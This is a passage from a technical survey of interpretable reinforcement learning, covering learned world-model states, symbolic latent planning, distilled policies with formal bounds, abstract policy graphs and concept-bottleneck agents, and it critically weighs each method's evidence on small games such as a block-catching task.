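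Without the loss that keeps states apart, all the learned states collapsed towards a single point. Replacing that loss with an autoencoder's reconstruction loss made the collapse less severe but didn't prevent it. A powerful decoder can reconstruct the maze from states that differ only slightly, so good reconstruction doesn't force the encoder to spread them out.

In the catching game, CRAR learned three features and caught every block after 50,000 training steps. Blocks started only at the far left or the far right, so the block's column had only two possible values. Based on plots, François-Lavet and colleagues call the learned states interpretable. They didn't fit probes to the features, although they knew the true positions, and they didn't ask anyone else to interpret the plots.

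The evidence that planning helps comes from a harder test, in which each maze had 16 randomly placed inner walls and three keys. The agent earned 1 for each key and lost 0.1 for every other step. It learned from 200,000 random steps, enough to finish about 500 mazes, and then played in new ones. With planning, it scored higher than an agent that used only learned action values, and higher than planners that used the learned model without learned values to guide the search. With 500,000 training steps, planning was no longer crucial.

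The learned state in this test consisted of three 8 by 8 maps, or 192 numbers, which are much harder for a person to take in than two features in a single plot. The readable plots and the benefit of planning therefore come from different experiments with very different learned states.

A transfer test used the same mazes with light and dark reversed. The researchers retrained only the encoder, using 100 pairs of images, so that each negative image produced the same learned state as the original. The agent then continued the task without further training, while an agent without this step had to relearn it. This could also help with explanation, because any meanings already worked out for the features would still apply to the new images.

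### Splitting the state by what the agent controls

CRAR's learned state mixes the agent's position with the layout of the maze. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) divides the state into a controllable part $x^c$ and an uncontrollable part $x^u$. One model predicts the next $x^c$ from the whole state and the action. Another predicts the next $x^u$ from the current $x^u$ alone, which discourages the encoder from storing anything in $x^u$ that depends on the action.

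Information about walls could still end up in both $x^c$ and $x^u$, since walls are equally predictable with or without the action. The researchers therefore train another network to predict $x^u$ from $x^c$, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail.

In the catching game, the controllable part of the state had two features, one more than the paddle needs, and the uncontrollable part was a 6 by 6 map. The ball's position had a negligible effect on the controllable features. This separation helps with the variables that Action-Controllable Factorization leaves out of its guarantee, because the ball gets its own part of the state. But that part has 36 numbers, and the method does not assign one to the ball's column and another to its row.

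Kooi and colleagues tested planning in random mazes with more than 25 million possible layouts. The walls never move, so the planner predicted only the two controllable features and left the other 36 numbers unchanged. The agent that planned three steps ahead did better than one with the same learned state and no planning, and better than one whose encoder had learned only from rewards.

This shortcut relies on the designer knowing that the walls don't move. In the catching game, the block falls along the same path whatever the agent does. A planner could therefore predict the path once and reuse it for every sequence of actions. With three possible actions at each step and a search depth of three, it would need three predictions for the block instead of 39.

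The reward-trained agent performed about as well as the agent with readable states and no planning, even though a plot of its learned states showed very little structure. Kooi and colleagues say that they had to inspect plots of the learned states to find suitable training settings, so the readable plots depended on human selection. They show that readable states are possible in these small worlds, but not how often training would produce them without someone checking.

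Replacing the action-conditioned model with an inverse model gave poor results in the random mazes. In a dead end where only the way left is open, the other three actions all leave the agent where it is, so an inverse model cannot infer from the two observations which of them the agent took. A forward model avoids this problem because it only has to predict that the agent stays put.

### Plans made of yes-or-no symbols

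CRAR's features are continuous numbers. Classical planners instead search through states made of true-or-false facts, with rules about when each action is possible and what it changes. For a sliding-tile puzzle, one rule might be that a tile can move up if the space above it is empty. Given such rules, some planners can guarantee the shortest solution, but someone has to write the facts and the rules.

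Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, introduced Latplan, which learns both from unlabelled images. It works in four steps:

1. An autoencoder learns to turn each image into a list of bits and to redraw the image from the bits.
2. Pairs of images from before and after a move provide the data for a model of the possible moves.
3. The user supplies an image of the start and an image of the goal, and a planner finds a path between their bit lists.
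4. The decoder turns every state along the path into an image.

Latplan trains its autoencoder with a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which lets feature values lie between 0 and 1 early in training and gradually pushes each one to 0 or 1. It can't simply learn continuous features and round them afterwards, because the decoder would never have learned to redraw images from exact zeros and ones.

Asai and Fukunaga applied Latplan to image versions of the 8-puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi and LightsOut, a puzzle in which the player tries to switch off all the lights. Latplan's model of moves has two versions. One produces a file that standard planners can read, but it needs examples of every possible transition. The other learns from a small sample of transitions, but it only generates possible next states, so it needs its own search program.

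A plan is readable only if the reader knows what its symbols mean. Asai and Fukunaga acknowledge that the meaning of Latplan's bits isn't necessarily clear to people. A handwritten state might record that tile 6 is in the top row, while Latplan's might record that bit 14 is true. Readers therefore follow the plan as a series of pictures. The pictures show clearly what happens next, but they are less useful for explaining why the other tile wasn't moved first, because the rule that makes a move possible or useful is written in bits. A program could also decode the alternative path into pictures, but the reader would have to spot the difference that matters.

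Some bits can also flip at random for identical or nearly identical images, as Asai and Kajino (2019) found in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*. The 8-puzzle has 181,440 reachable arrangements, for which 18 bits are enough, but their example uses 100 bits, and the decoder can ignore the spare ones. If ten bits are random, a single arrangement has 1,024 different codes.

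Because random bits can give the same arrangement several codes, the planner may explore that arrangement many times as if it were new. It may also reach one code for an arrangement when the only known way forward starts from another. A test of image quality wouldn't reveal either problem, because the random bits don't affect how well the decoder redraws the image.

Part of the cause lies in the standard loss for this kind of autoencoder. Besides the reconstruction error, it contains the term

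$$N\log 2 - \sum_{n=1}^{N} H(b_n \mid o)$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $H(b_n \mid o)$ is the randomness, or entropy, of bit $n$ for a given image. Minimising this term makes every bit as random as possible unless the decoder needs it. Asai and Kajino discovered that Latplan's code used a different loss, which partly suppressed the randomness, and that this difference was essential to its early success. They added a penalty that pushes unused bits towards "false", which made the bits more stable and raised Latplan's success rate.

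A later paper with the same title as the original, *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), builds the preference into the training target by setting each bit's probability of being true to 0.1 instead of 0.5. Two random samples of an unused bit then disagree 18% of the time instead of 50%. If the program always takes the likelier value, an unused bit is always false.

Readable symbols require stable bits, because nobody can name a bit that changes while the picture stays the same. Stability isn't enough, though, since a stable bit might be true whenever tile 3 is in the top row or tile 5 is in the centre. The 2021 version of Latplan still presents its plans as images and requires a single, fully specified goal. A handwritten model would also accept a partial goal, such as getting tile 1 into the corner. To express that goal in Latplan, the user would have to know which bits describe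 tile 1.

### Sparse states and simpler predictions

*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, August 2026) learns sparse states, in which many features are exactly zero and none are negative. The features are continuous but also act somewhat like on-off symbols. The encoder and predictor learn from images and actions much as in LeJEPA, but the target is a bell-like distribution with its negative values set to zero. Rotating this distribution changes it, so the objective depends on the choice of axes, unlike LeJEPA's Gaussian objective. However, the researchers don't prove that the features match the variables of the world.

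They have a theoretical reason to expect that sparse states are easier to predict. Imagine dividing the world into $N$ small cells and giving the learned state one feature per cell, which is 1 for the current cell and 0 elsewhere. Each action then sends every cell to another cell, and a table, or matrix, can represent this exactly. In the simplified catching game, 46,656 features would describe every move without error. In a continuous world, the error of a one-step prediction is at most

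$$(L+1)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from a point to the centre of its cell and $L$ limits how much a step can magnify the distance between two states. With three variables, halving $\varepsilon$ requires eight times as many cells, so this soon becomes impractical. LpWM's states are a compromise in which 28% to 63% of the features are nonzero.

To plan, the program encodes an image of the goal and tries 300 action sequences in the model. It keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal in the learned space and draws new sequences similar to those. It repeats this process for 30 rounds in total. Kuang and colleagues compared LpWM with LeWM, an otherwise similar method whose features are almost never zero. The main task was PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position.

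| Predictor | Parameters, with 384 features | Gain in success rate from sparse states |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one frame | 0.30 million | none, as both methods fail |
| Linear, three frames | 0.59 million | 11 to 23 points |
| Linear plus a nonlinear layer | 0.74 million | 24 to 57 points |
| The same, with matrices that depend on the state | 0.81 million | 36 to 45 points |
| Transformer, one layer | 5.6 million | no clear gain |
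| Transformer, six layers | 25.8 million | no clear gain |

The ranges cover learned states with 384 to 4,096 features. Each result is the best from a search over training settings, with one training run per setting, so the smaller gains are less certain. In Wall, an easier navigation task, even the simplest predictor succeeded almost every time with either kind of state. Sparse states thus let a small predictor achieve results that otherwise require a large one, but they don't improve on the large one's results. Even the small predictors have far too many parameters for a person to read.

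The best evidence for interpretability comes from Piecewise, an open room divided into zones that each push the agent in a fixed direction. The set of nonzero features, out of 192, predicted the agent's zone with 94% to 99% accuracy, while the sizes of the features predicted its position more accurately than the set did. This pattern held when all zones looked the same, so the encoder must have learned the zones from how the agent moved.

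LpWM also planned better than LeWM here. With four zones and random goals, it succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for LeWM. With nine zones, the success rates were 58.7% and 50.0%. Both methods succeeded at least 99% of the time when the goals came from recorded episodes.

These results show that a probe can identify the zone from the pattern of nonzero features. The researchers knew the zones in advance, though, and didn't test whether a person could discover them from the features.

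In an experiment with a robot arm that moves a cube, the researchers expected the set of nonzero features to change when the gripper touched the cube. Instead, the amount of change from frame to frame had a correlation of 0.87 with the arm's movement and only 0.05 with contact. An extra loss that discourages changes in the set lowered the correlation with movement to 0.40 and raised the correlation with contact to 0.61.

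Planning success stayed the same, so two agents could plan equally well even though their active features tracked different things. The cube task may be too easy to reveal a difference, since its goals are only 25 steps away.

### What a successful plan proves

If an agent reaches its goals by planning, its learned state and model must together contain enough information to choose good actions in the situations tested. A failed plan doesn't prove that the encoder discarded something important, because the predictor may be at fault. On PushT, for example, planning with LeWM's states failed with small predictors but worked with transformers.

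Botteghi, Poel and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional State and Action Representation Learning with MDP Homomorphism Metrics*, set out conditions for a stronger conclusion. In a world without randomness, let $f$ turn a state into a learned state and $g$ turn an action into a learned action. The conditions are

$$\bar T\big(f(s),\, g(a)\big) = f\big(T(s,a)\big), \qquad \bar R\big(f(s),\, g(a)\big) = R(s,a)$$

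where $T$ and $R$ are the true transitions and rewards and $\bar T$ and $\bar R$ are the model's. In other words, predicting the next learned state must give the same result as acting in the world and encoding the outcome, and the rewards must agree. If this holds for every state and action, the best policy in the model is also a best policy in the world.

A model can yield a perfect policy and still violate the conditions, as the 190-state version of the small catching game does by leaving out the walls. To trust a model-based explanation of why an agent rejected an action, researchers have to test the model's predictions for rejected actions as well as the plans it produces.

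A state can also meet the conditions without being readable. In the catching game, the single code number meets them as well as the two columns and the row do, because both representations identify every state exactly.

### Guarantees for a distilled policy

We can't expect exact agreement from a trained network, but we can measure how far a model is from it. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a policy that already works and record its behaviour. They use the recordings to train an encoder that outputs abstract states made of bits, a model of the transitions between those states, and a simpler "distilled" policy that acts on them.

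Their models range from 9 bits and two actions (512 abstract states) to 16 bits and five actions (65,536 abstract states). These models are small enough for a model checker, a program that can calculate, for example, how likely the distilled policy is to reach a failure.

The calculation is useful only if the model resembles the world. To check this, Delgrange and colleagues run the distilled policy for $n$ steps and compute

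$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[1 - \bar T\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t\big)\Big]$$

The loss is 0.2 if the model assigns an average probability of 0.8 to the abstract state that comes next. About 33,400 steps are enough to estimate the expected loss to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. The loss can overstate the model's error when the world is random. For example, a model that correctly assigns a probability of 0.5 to each side of a fair coin still has a loss of 0.5.

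The method was able to reproduce the original policy's return on five control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. In most runs, the transition loss ended up between 0.2 and 0.6. For events such as reaching a failure, the average gap between the model's discounted probability and the true one is at most

$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$$

where $L$ is the transition loss. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, the bound is 1.8, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The loss would have to be below about 0.11 for the bound to rule anything out. At these losses, the good returns are stronger evidence for the distilled policy than the bound is.

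The bound is also an average over the states that the distilled policy visits, so it gives a weaker guarantee for two particular states with the same bits if the policy rarely visits them. If each accounts for one visit in 1,000, the bound on the difference between their values is 2,000 times the average bound. Rare states, such as the moments before a crash, may be the ones that someone wants explained.

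All these guarantees apply to the distilled policy. The original policy may choose different moves even if it earns the same return, so an explanation based on the distilled model might not describe the original accurately. Deploying the distilled policy avoids this problem.

People can read some of the bits. The designer labels the facts that the model checker needs, such as whether the agent has failed, and the encoder copies each label into a reserved bit. The model checker can therefore compute the chance of failure in terms that people understand, but the states leading up to the failure still consist mostly of unlabeled bits.

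## Experiments in explaining a policy through groups of states

While a planner has to predict what every possible action would do, someone who wants an overview of a trained agent may only need to know what it does and where that leads. An abstract policy graph gives this overview. Each box stands for a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow shows how likely the agent is to pass from one group to another. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced these graphs and a program that builds them. The program needs a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, the policy's value function and a record of transitions, which can be left over from training.

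### How to build the graph

The program assumes that every state is a list of yes-or-no features. It works in four steps:

1. It discards the recorded transitions in which the current policy would have acted differently and sorts the rest by action, which gives one group per action.
2. For every feature in every group, it calculates how much the value of a state depends on that feature.
3. It takes the group with the highest score, splits it in two on the highest-scoring feature and scores both halves again. It repeats this until no score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$.
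4. It draws arrows between the groups. The number on an arrow is the share of the first group's transitions that end in the second. All finished episodes go to a single end box.

The score in step 2 is the size of

$$I_f = (\bar V_0 - \bar V_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $\bar V_0$ and $\bar V_1$ are the average values of the group's states without and with feature $f$, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of such states. The finished groups share an action and have similar values, much like the abstraction that keeps the best action and its value.

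Topin and Veloso interpret the score as the expected change in value when the feature switches. But the square root is never more than 0.5, so a threshold of 1 can leave a difference of 2 or more inside a group. The score can also miss features that matter only in combination. If states are valuable when two features match and worthless when they differ, each feature may score zero on its own, in which case the program stops.

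The running time is at most proportional to the number of transitions times the square of the number of features. Each split fixes one feature for the states in a group, so no transition can go through more splits than there are features. The program scores all the features again at each split. For 20 features and 10,000 transitions, this is roughly 4 million steps.

Topin and Veloso tested the program on PrereqWorld, an artificial manufacturing task. The agent has to make one item, which requires other items, which may require others in turn. Each feature records whether the agent has a particular item. With 15 items, there are 32,768 states. Given transitions from 10% of the unfinished states, the program was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered in a given state. With 80% of the states, it was right 98.7% of the time. The graphs also predicted the agent's later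 actions correctly when the task had no randomness, but with randomness, their accuracy fell steadily as they predicted further ahead.

One test varied the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824, and the number of boxes grew more slowly than the number of features. This is the best evidence that the graphs stay small. But the transitions recorded in this test covered half of all unfinished states, which meant 268 million transitions for the largest task. A running time that is linear in the number of transitions doesn't help much if that number has to grow this fast. The value functions also came from exact planning, so the tests don't show how well the program works with a neural network's estimates.

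### A graph for the catching game

On the 10 by 10 grid, the catching game has 900 unfinished states. Suppose we describe each with four yes-or-no features: whether the block is to the left of the paddle, whether it is to the right, whether it is within reach (no more columns away than there are moves left), and whether the paddle touches a wall. The agent always moves towards the block, and the record contains one transition from each state.

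Sorting by action gives 405 states for "left", 405 for "right" and 90 for "stay". In the "left" group, the average value is 0.61 when the block is within reach and −0.84 when it isn't. The score for reach is 1.46 × 0.457, or about 0.66, compared with 0.10 for the wall. Topin and Veloso suggest setting the threshold to the smallest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. That gap is zero here because several moves are often equally good, so this example uses 0.2. The program splits "left" and "right" on reach and then stops.

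| Box | Move | States | Where the agent goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block to the left, within reach | left | 285 | same box 72%, overhead 25%, end 3% |
| Block to the left, out of reach | left | 120 | same box 70%, end 30% |
| Block overhead | stay | 90 | same box 89%, end 11% |
| Block to the right, within reach | right | 285 | same box 72%, overhead 25%, end 3% |
| Block to the right, out of reach | right | 120 | same box 70%, end 30% |

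The three-state version mixed possible catches with certain misses. These five boxes separate them, so a reader can see that the agent keeps chasing blocks it can't catch.

The percentages are less trustworthy. They assume that the next box depends only on the current one, which gives a round with the block overhead an 11% chance of ending at each step and an average of nine more steps. The true average is five, and anyone who knows the block's row can tell exactly when the round will end. The graph also has no arrows for moves the agent rejects, so it can't be used to explain why the agent didn't choose them.

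### Where the labels come from

The graph is easy to read because it uses features that a person chose and named in English, such as "within reach". Topin and Veloso assume that such features are available or that a processing step creates them, and the program only selects among them.

With a learned state, this step doesn't need a person, and the graph takes much less computation to build. If an encoder turned 1,296 black-and-white pixels into 16 bits, the number of features would fall by a factor of 81 and the bound on the running time by a factor of 6,561. But the first box might then be labeled "bit 3 on, bit 11 off", which is as hard to read as Latplan's symbols.

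Separate, well-named variables don't fully solve this problem. An encoder that recovered both columns and the row would still not provide "within reach", which requires comparing all three. Tests on one variable at a time, such as whether the block is in the left half, could only approximate "within reach", and would need many more boxes to do so.

Most researchers therefore let people supply the meaning. Of the five papers in Saulières's survey that compute abstract states for a graph, three rely on predicates (true-or-false statements about a state) that someone defined in advance. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes each group in a sentence, but it also builds that sentence from predicates that people wrote. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses a language model to summarize the policy from a log of what the agent did, but it still assumes that a captioning program can already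 put every observation and action into words.

### Groups that share a pattern of attention

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, object that the boxes in earlier graphs are hard to interpret, and that people have no feel for the state values used to form them. Their method groups states by which features the policy relies on. Each group has an attention map with one number between 0 and 1 per feature. To check a map, the method blends the state $s$ with a fixed baseline $s_0$, the state in which an episode starts:

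$$\hat s = g \odot s + (1-g) \odot s_0$$

Here $g$ is the attention map, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. A feature with attention 1 keeps its value, and one with attention 0 gets its value from the start state. In the catching game, a map that gives both columns 1 and the row 0 would not change the agent's moves, because the agent ignores the row.

One network assigns states to groups, and another layer turns the groups into maps. Training them together minimises the change in the policy's action probabilities between $s$ and $\hat s$. Two further loss terms push each state firmly into one group and keep the maps sparse. The method does not use the agent's action directly to form the groups.

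Bekkemoen and Langseth then replaced the policy with its summary. They assigned each group the action with the highest average probability, and the agent took that action in every state in the group. The last column of the table shows the results of the same test for groups formed by clustering similar states.

| Task | Groups | Return of the original policy | One action per ASAP group | One action per group of similar states |
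|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 44 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 51 |

A policy based on only eleven groups of states plays Flappy Bird almost as well as the neural network, even though one badly timed flap ends the episode. The maps show that in one of the two groups where the agent mainly flaps, it attends to the position of the next pipe, especially the lower edge of the gap, and to the pipe after that. It also uses its own rotation but not its velocity.

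The baseline makes the maps easy to misread. If the policy would choose the same action in a state as in the start state, attention can be zero for every feature, as it is for one of the five groups in Mountain Car. In a catching game that always started with the block on the left, the map could be empty for every state that calls for a move to the left, and a reader might conclude that the agent was ignoring the block.

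ASAP also needs low-dimensional states with readable features, such as the 12 named measurements in its version of Flappy Bird. Bekkemoen and Langseth leave unresolved how to represent the groups when the input is pixels. They chose the number of groups by running the method several times and inspecting the results, and they didn't test the explanations on users.

### Groups that share a destination

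*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states by where the policy leads. The method connects every pair of states with an arrow of length $-\log f(s,s')$, where $f(s,s')$ is the probability that the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Adding lengths along a route corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route between two states is also the most likely one. The method puts states into the same "meta-state" if likely routes connect them. It also favours adding a state to a meta-state if many of the routes out of the meta-state pass through that state.

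The method then picks "strategic states" in each meta-state as intermediate goals. These are far apart and lie on many of the routes out of the meta-state. In Four Rooms, on an 11 by 11 grid, the four meta-states matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. Grouping the same states by action produced scattered patches that are hard to describe. However, the agent can take several actions within one meta-state, so the meta-state shows where the agent is heading but not its next move.

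Finding routes between all pairs of states is impossible in a large game. Luss and colleagues considered compressing the states with a variational autoencoder, but rejected this because it gives little control over how states are grouped and can make the groups unreadable. They kept the original states and limited the explanation to those within a few moves of the current one. In a small version of Pac-Man with five actions, eight moves could in principle lead to 390,625 states. Pac-Man and the ghost often move back and forth, so the number is closer to what two or three actions would give, which is between 256 and 6,561.

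The researchers trained one Pac-Man policy to eat food and another to hunt the ghost, then asked people to tell from explanations which policy was which. Removing five likely duplicates left 32 responses. People did better with strategic states than with rules from a decision tree that groups states by action ($p = 0.01$). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the others. The result supports this way of grouping states, but the participants saw pictures of the game and did not have to decipher learned features.

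### Training the agent to fit its graph

Unlike the methods above, *ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, changes the agent to make it easier to summarise. The agent trains on abstract states, so it has to treat all the states within an abstract state alike. ATA then clusters the abstract states so that each cluster corresponds to a single action, and the clusters become the nodes of an abstract policy graph.

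The method builds on an observation that graphs with larger clusters tend to have higher fidelity. This makes more sense as a comparison between agents than between graphs of the same agent. A few large clusters can describe an agent well if it takes the same action across wide regions, whereas an agent that frequently switches actions needs many small ones. For a given agent, merging two clusters in a graph can never improve the graph's best possible match with the agent.

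ATA achieved up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method while keeping rewards competitive. In a user study, it improved people's predictions of what the agent would do by an average of 35.7%, which is more direct evidence of understanding than a preference survey would give.

How much performance agents lose with coarser states depends on the task. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) trained agents on abstract states at three levels of detail. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, the coarsest level gave almost the same performance as the finest. In Mountain Car and Cart Pole, finer states gave better results.

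Each group can also have a simple rule instead of one action. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) starts with one linear formula for the whole state space, then splits regions where the formula performs poorly and merges neighbouring regions whose formulas are similar. This suits robots with continuous actions, but a reader has to understand a formula for every region.

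### A causal summary of success and failure

A graph of boxes shows what an agent does but not which parts of its behaviour decide whether it succeeds. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for these parts by interfering with the agent. They add a small random shift to each action before it takes effect and record the total reward $Y$. Their program then learns two functions. The function $\tau$ condenses all the states and actions of an episode into one number $Z$, the "cause", and $\omega$ condenses all the shifts $i$ into another number. The summary is a model with only two variables:

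$$Z = Z_0 + \omega(i), \qquad Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}$$

where $Z_0$ is the random value that $Z$ would have without any shift. Training makes two routes agree. Shifting the actions in the real system and then condensing the episode should give the same distribution as shifting $Z$ directly in the summary. The rule resembles the earlier conditions for an exact planning model, but here the model only has to account for the reward.

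If many different summaries agreed equally well with the data, none of them could count as the explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact summary is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, under these conditions:

- Noise and shifts simply add to the states and actions, and the noise in these is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Gaussian noise qualifies.
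- The cause affects the reward, so $\alpha$ isn't zero.
- The summary is exact for every possible shift to every state and action variable it uses.

The proof compares two exact summaries. Both predict the same average reward under every shift, so their difference averages to zero under every shift. Averaging over noise works like blurring a picture. A blur whose Fourier transform is never zero doesn't completely erase any pattern, so a difference that is zero after blurring must have been zero before.

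In the experiments on agents, the researchers shifted only the actions, not the states. This fails the last condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting explanations are unique. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that infinitely many summaries can reach zero training loss if the shifts leave out part of the range. They added a penalty that keeps $Z$ close to Gaussian, and it helped most in artificial systems where the shifts were small compared with the noise. In ten artificial systems that met the conditions, the program found the known answer.

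To keep $\tau$ readable, they build it as a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each time step. A reader sees one heat map per variable, with time on one axis and the variable's value on the other. For one Pendulum policy, the maps showed that the agent did better when it swung clockwise from the right than anticlockwise from the left, although the task is symmetric. A linear version of the method did not detect this difference. For another policy, the maps showed that more negative torque would help, and the researchers confirmed that the agent often let the pole tip over in the positive direction.

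In simulated table tennis, the maps linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early, and to balls that bounced near the net or flew towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with the findings about the ball. A graph labelled only with actions wouldn't reveal these weaknesses, but finding them took 10 million simulated episodes and about 3,400 processor-hours.

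Like the graphs, the method depends on readable inputs. For Pendulum, the researchers replaced the pole's horizontal and vertical coordinates with its angle because the angle is more natural. The sum also can't express some relationships between variables. For example, whether the paddle catches the block depends on whether their columns match, and adding a function of one column to a function of the other can't represent that. Someone would have to supply the offset between the columns as a feature.

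### Size, fidelity and readability

*ReShap* uses a common definition of fidelity, the share of states in which the summary $\pi_{\text{sum}}$ and the agent's policy $\pi$ choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{sum}}(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

In the catching game, a single box labelled "left" has a fidelity of 45%. Two boxes, "left" and "right", can reach 90%, and adding "stay" makes it 100%. Going from three boxes to five doesn't raise fidelity, but only the five-box graph separates possible catches from certain misses, so a designer can't use fidelity to decide when to stop splitting boxes.

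The measure also counts every state equally. The Flappy Bird agent does nothing most of the time, so a single box labelled "do nothing" would agree with it in most states, but a bird controlled that way would crash. Bekkemoen and Langseth's test catches this kind of error because it uses the summary to play the game.

| Method | Size | Evidence that it matches the agent | Evidence that people can read it |
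|---|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso's graphs | boxes grow more slowly than features | up to 98.7% correct on which features matter | none from users |
| ASAP | 5 to 11 groups | returns near or above the original's | none from users |
| Luss and colleagues' meta-states | 4 in Four Rooms, nearby states only in large games | groups follow the policy's likely routes | people told two policies apart more accurately |
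| ATA | larger clusters than in earlier graphs | up to 26.63% higher fidelity | people's predictions improved by 35.7% on average |
| Kekić and colleagues' summaries | one cause, with a heat map per variable | known answers recovered in artificial systems | researchers' own reading of the maps |

The methods use different tasks and measures, so readers can't use the table to rank them. It does show that a small number of boxes is the easiest of the three qualities to achieve. Readable labels don't guarantee a small graph. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses only six predicates, such as whether the agents have found a victim, to describe a team of agents, but the resulting graph has 63 states and 577 arrows.

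### Is the summary about a simpler agent?

A short summary may describe a simpler agent than the real one. In Swimmer, using one action for each of ASAP's ten groups scored 338, while the original policy scored 306, so the two can't be behaving identically. A reader who studies the groups could learn a good way to swim without learning exactly how the original agent swims.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converts policies with memory into state machines, then merges any states that produce the same behaviour. In one test game, merging reduced the machine from 91 states to 10, with 100% accuracy before and after. In another game's machine, each observation led to the same state whatever came before, which showed that the policy wasn't using its memory.

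But Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that this kind of merging can combine states with different meanings and hide how the policy works. In the catching game, it would produce the three-state version again. They therefore start from the full machine and make only reductions that preserve the policy's key decision points. In seven Atari games and three control tasks, this revealed behaviour that earlier analyses had missed, though it left a larger graph.

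ATA simplifies the agent as well. A designer can also deploy the summary itself, as with a distilled policy. This works when the simpler agent performs well enough, as ASAP's groups do in Cart Pole, but it doesn't help explain decisions that a more complex agent has already made.

For those decisions, a summary needs testing in situations that the agent rarely reaches by itself. Kekić and colleagues did this for rewards using random shifts, but kept them small enough to leave the policy's usual behaviour largely intact. A similar test for a graph would push the paddle off course and check whether the agent's next moves still match the boxes. If they don't, the summary is too simple. If they do, the boxes predict the agent's moves, but their labels may still not give its reasons.

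## Experiments with features that people have named

Instead of summarising an agent after training, designers can build a concept bottleneck into it, so that the agent acts only through concepts, which are features that people have named. One network, $g$, turns the observation into concept values, and another, $f$, chooses the action from those values alone:

$$\pi(o) = f(g(o))$$

In the catching game, $g$ would turn the image into the paddle's column, the block's column and the block's row. Suppose the paddle is in column 20 and $g$ misreads the block's column as 28 instead of 12, so the paddle goes right. Someone looking at the three values can see why, change the 28 to 12, and watch the paddle go left. With the rotated features $u$ and $v$, the same person would see two wrong numbers and have no obvious way to fix them.

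The bottleneck makes the inputs to a decision readable, but not necessarily the rule that turns them into a decision. If $f$ is a neural network, a reader can see which values it received but not how it combined them.

Training usually minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}$$

The first rewards good play, and the second penalises wrong concept values. The second requires the true value of every concept for every training image, and an agent may see millions of images. A strict bottleneck also prevents the agent from acting on anything the designer left out. If the list of concepts omitted the block's column, the agent couldn't learn to catch the block, however long it trained. Van der Waa and colleagues' explanations couldn't mention an omitted consideration either, but their agent could still act on it.

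### From objects to relations to a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decision rule is readable too. Their SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) work in three stages:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or an object's speed.
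3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and a standard algorithm then converts it into a decision tree.

In Skiing, for example, one branch of the tree tests whether the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. If it does, the agent steers right.

The second stage supplies quantities like the offset in the catching game, which a tree that tests one column at a time can only approximate. When the researchers removed the relations, the tree-based agents did worse in six of nine Atari games. Agents that kept the neural network did clearly worse in only one, because a network can compute distances from its inputs.

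People can also guide a SCoBot by deleting objects, relations or actions that they consider irrelevant, and by defining extra rewards in terms of the concepts. The table gives average scores over three training runs. The deep agents learned from pixels with the same training algorithm.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot without guidance | SCoBot with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
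| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game. That is roughly right for the unguided agents, but the guided one clearly lost in Boxing. The guided agents' large gains in Kangaroo and Skiing also came partly from extra rewards that the deep agents didn't receive. And the deep agents scored far below what the same method had achieved with an older version of the Atari software, which was 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo.

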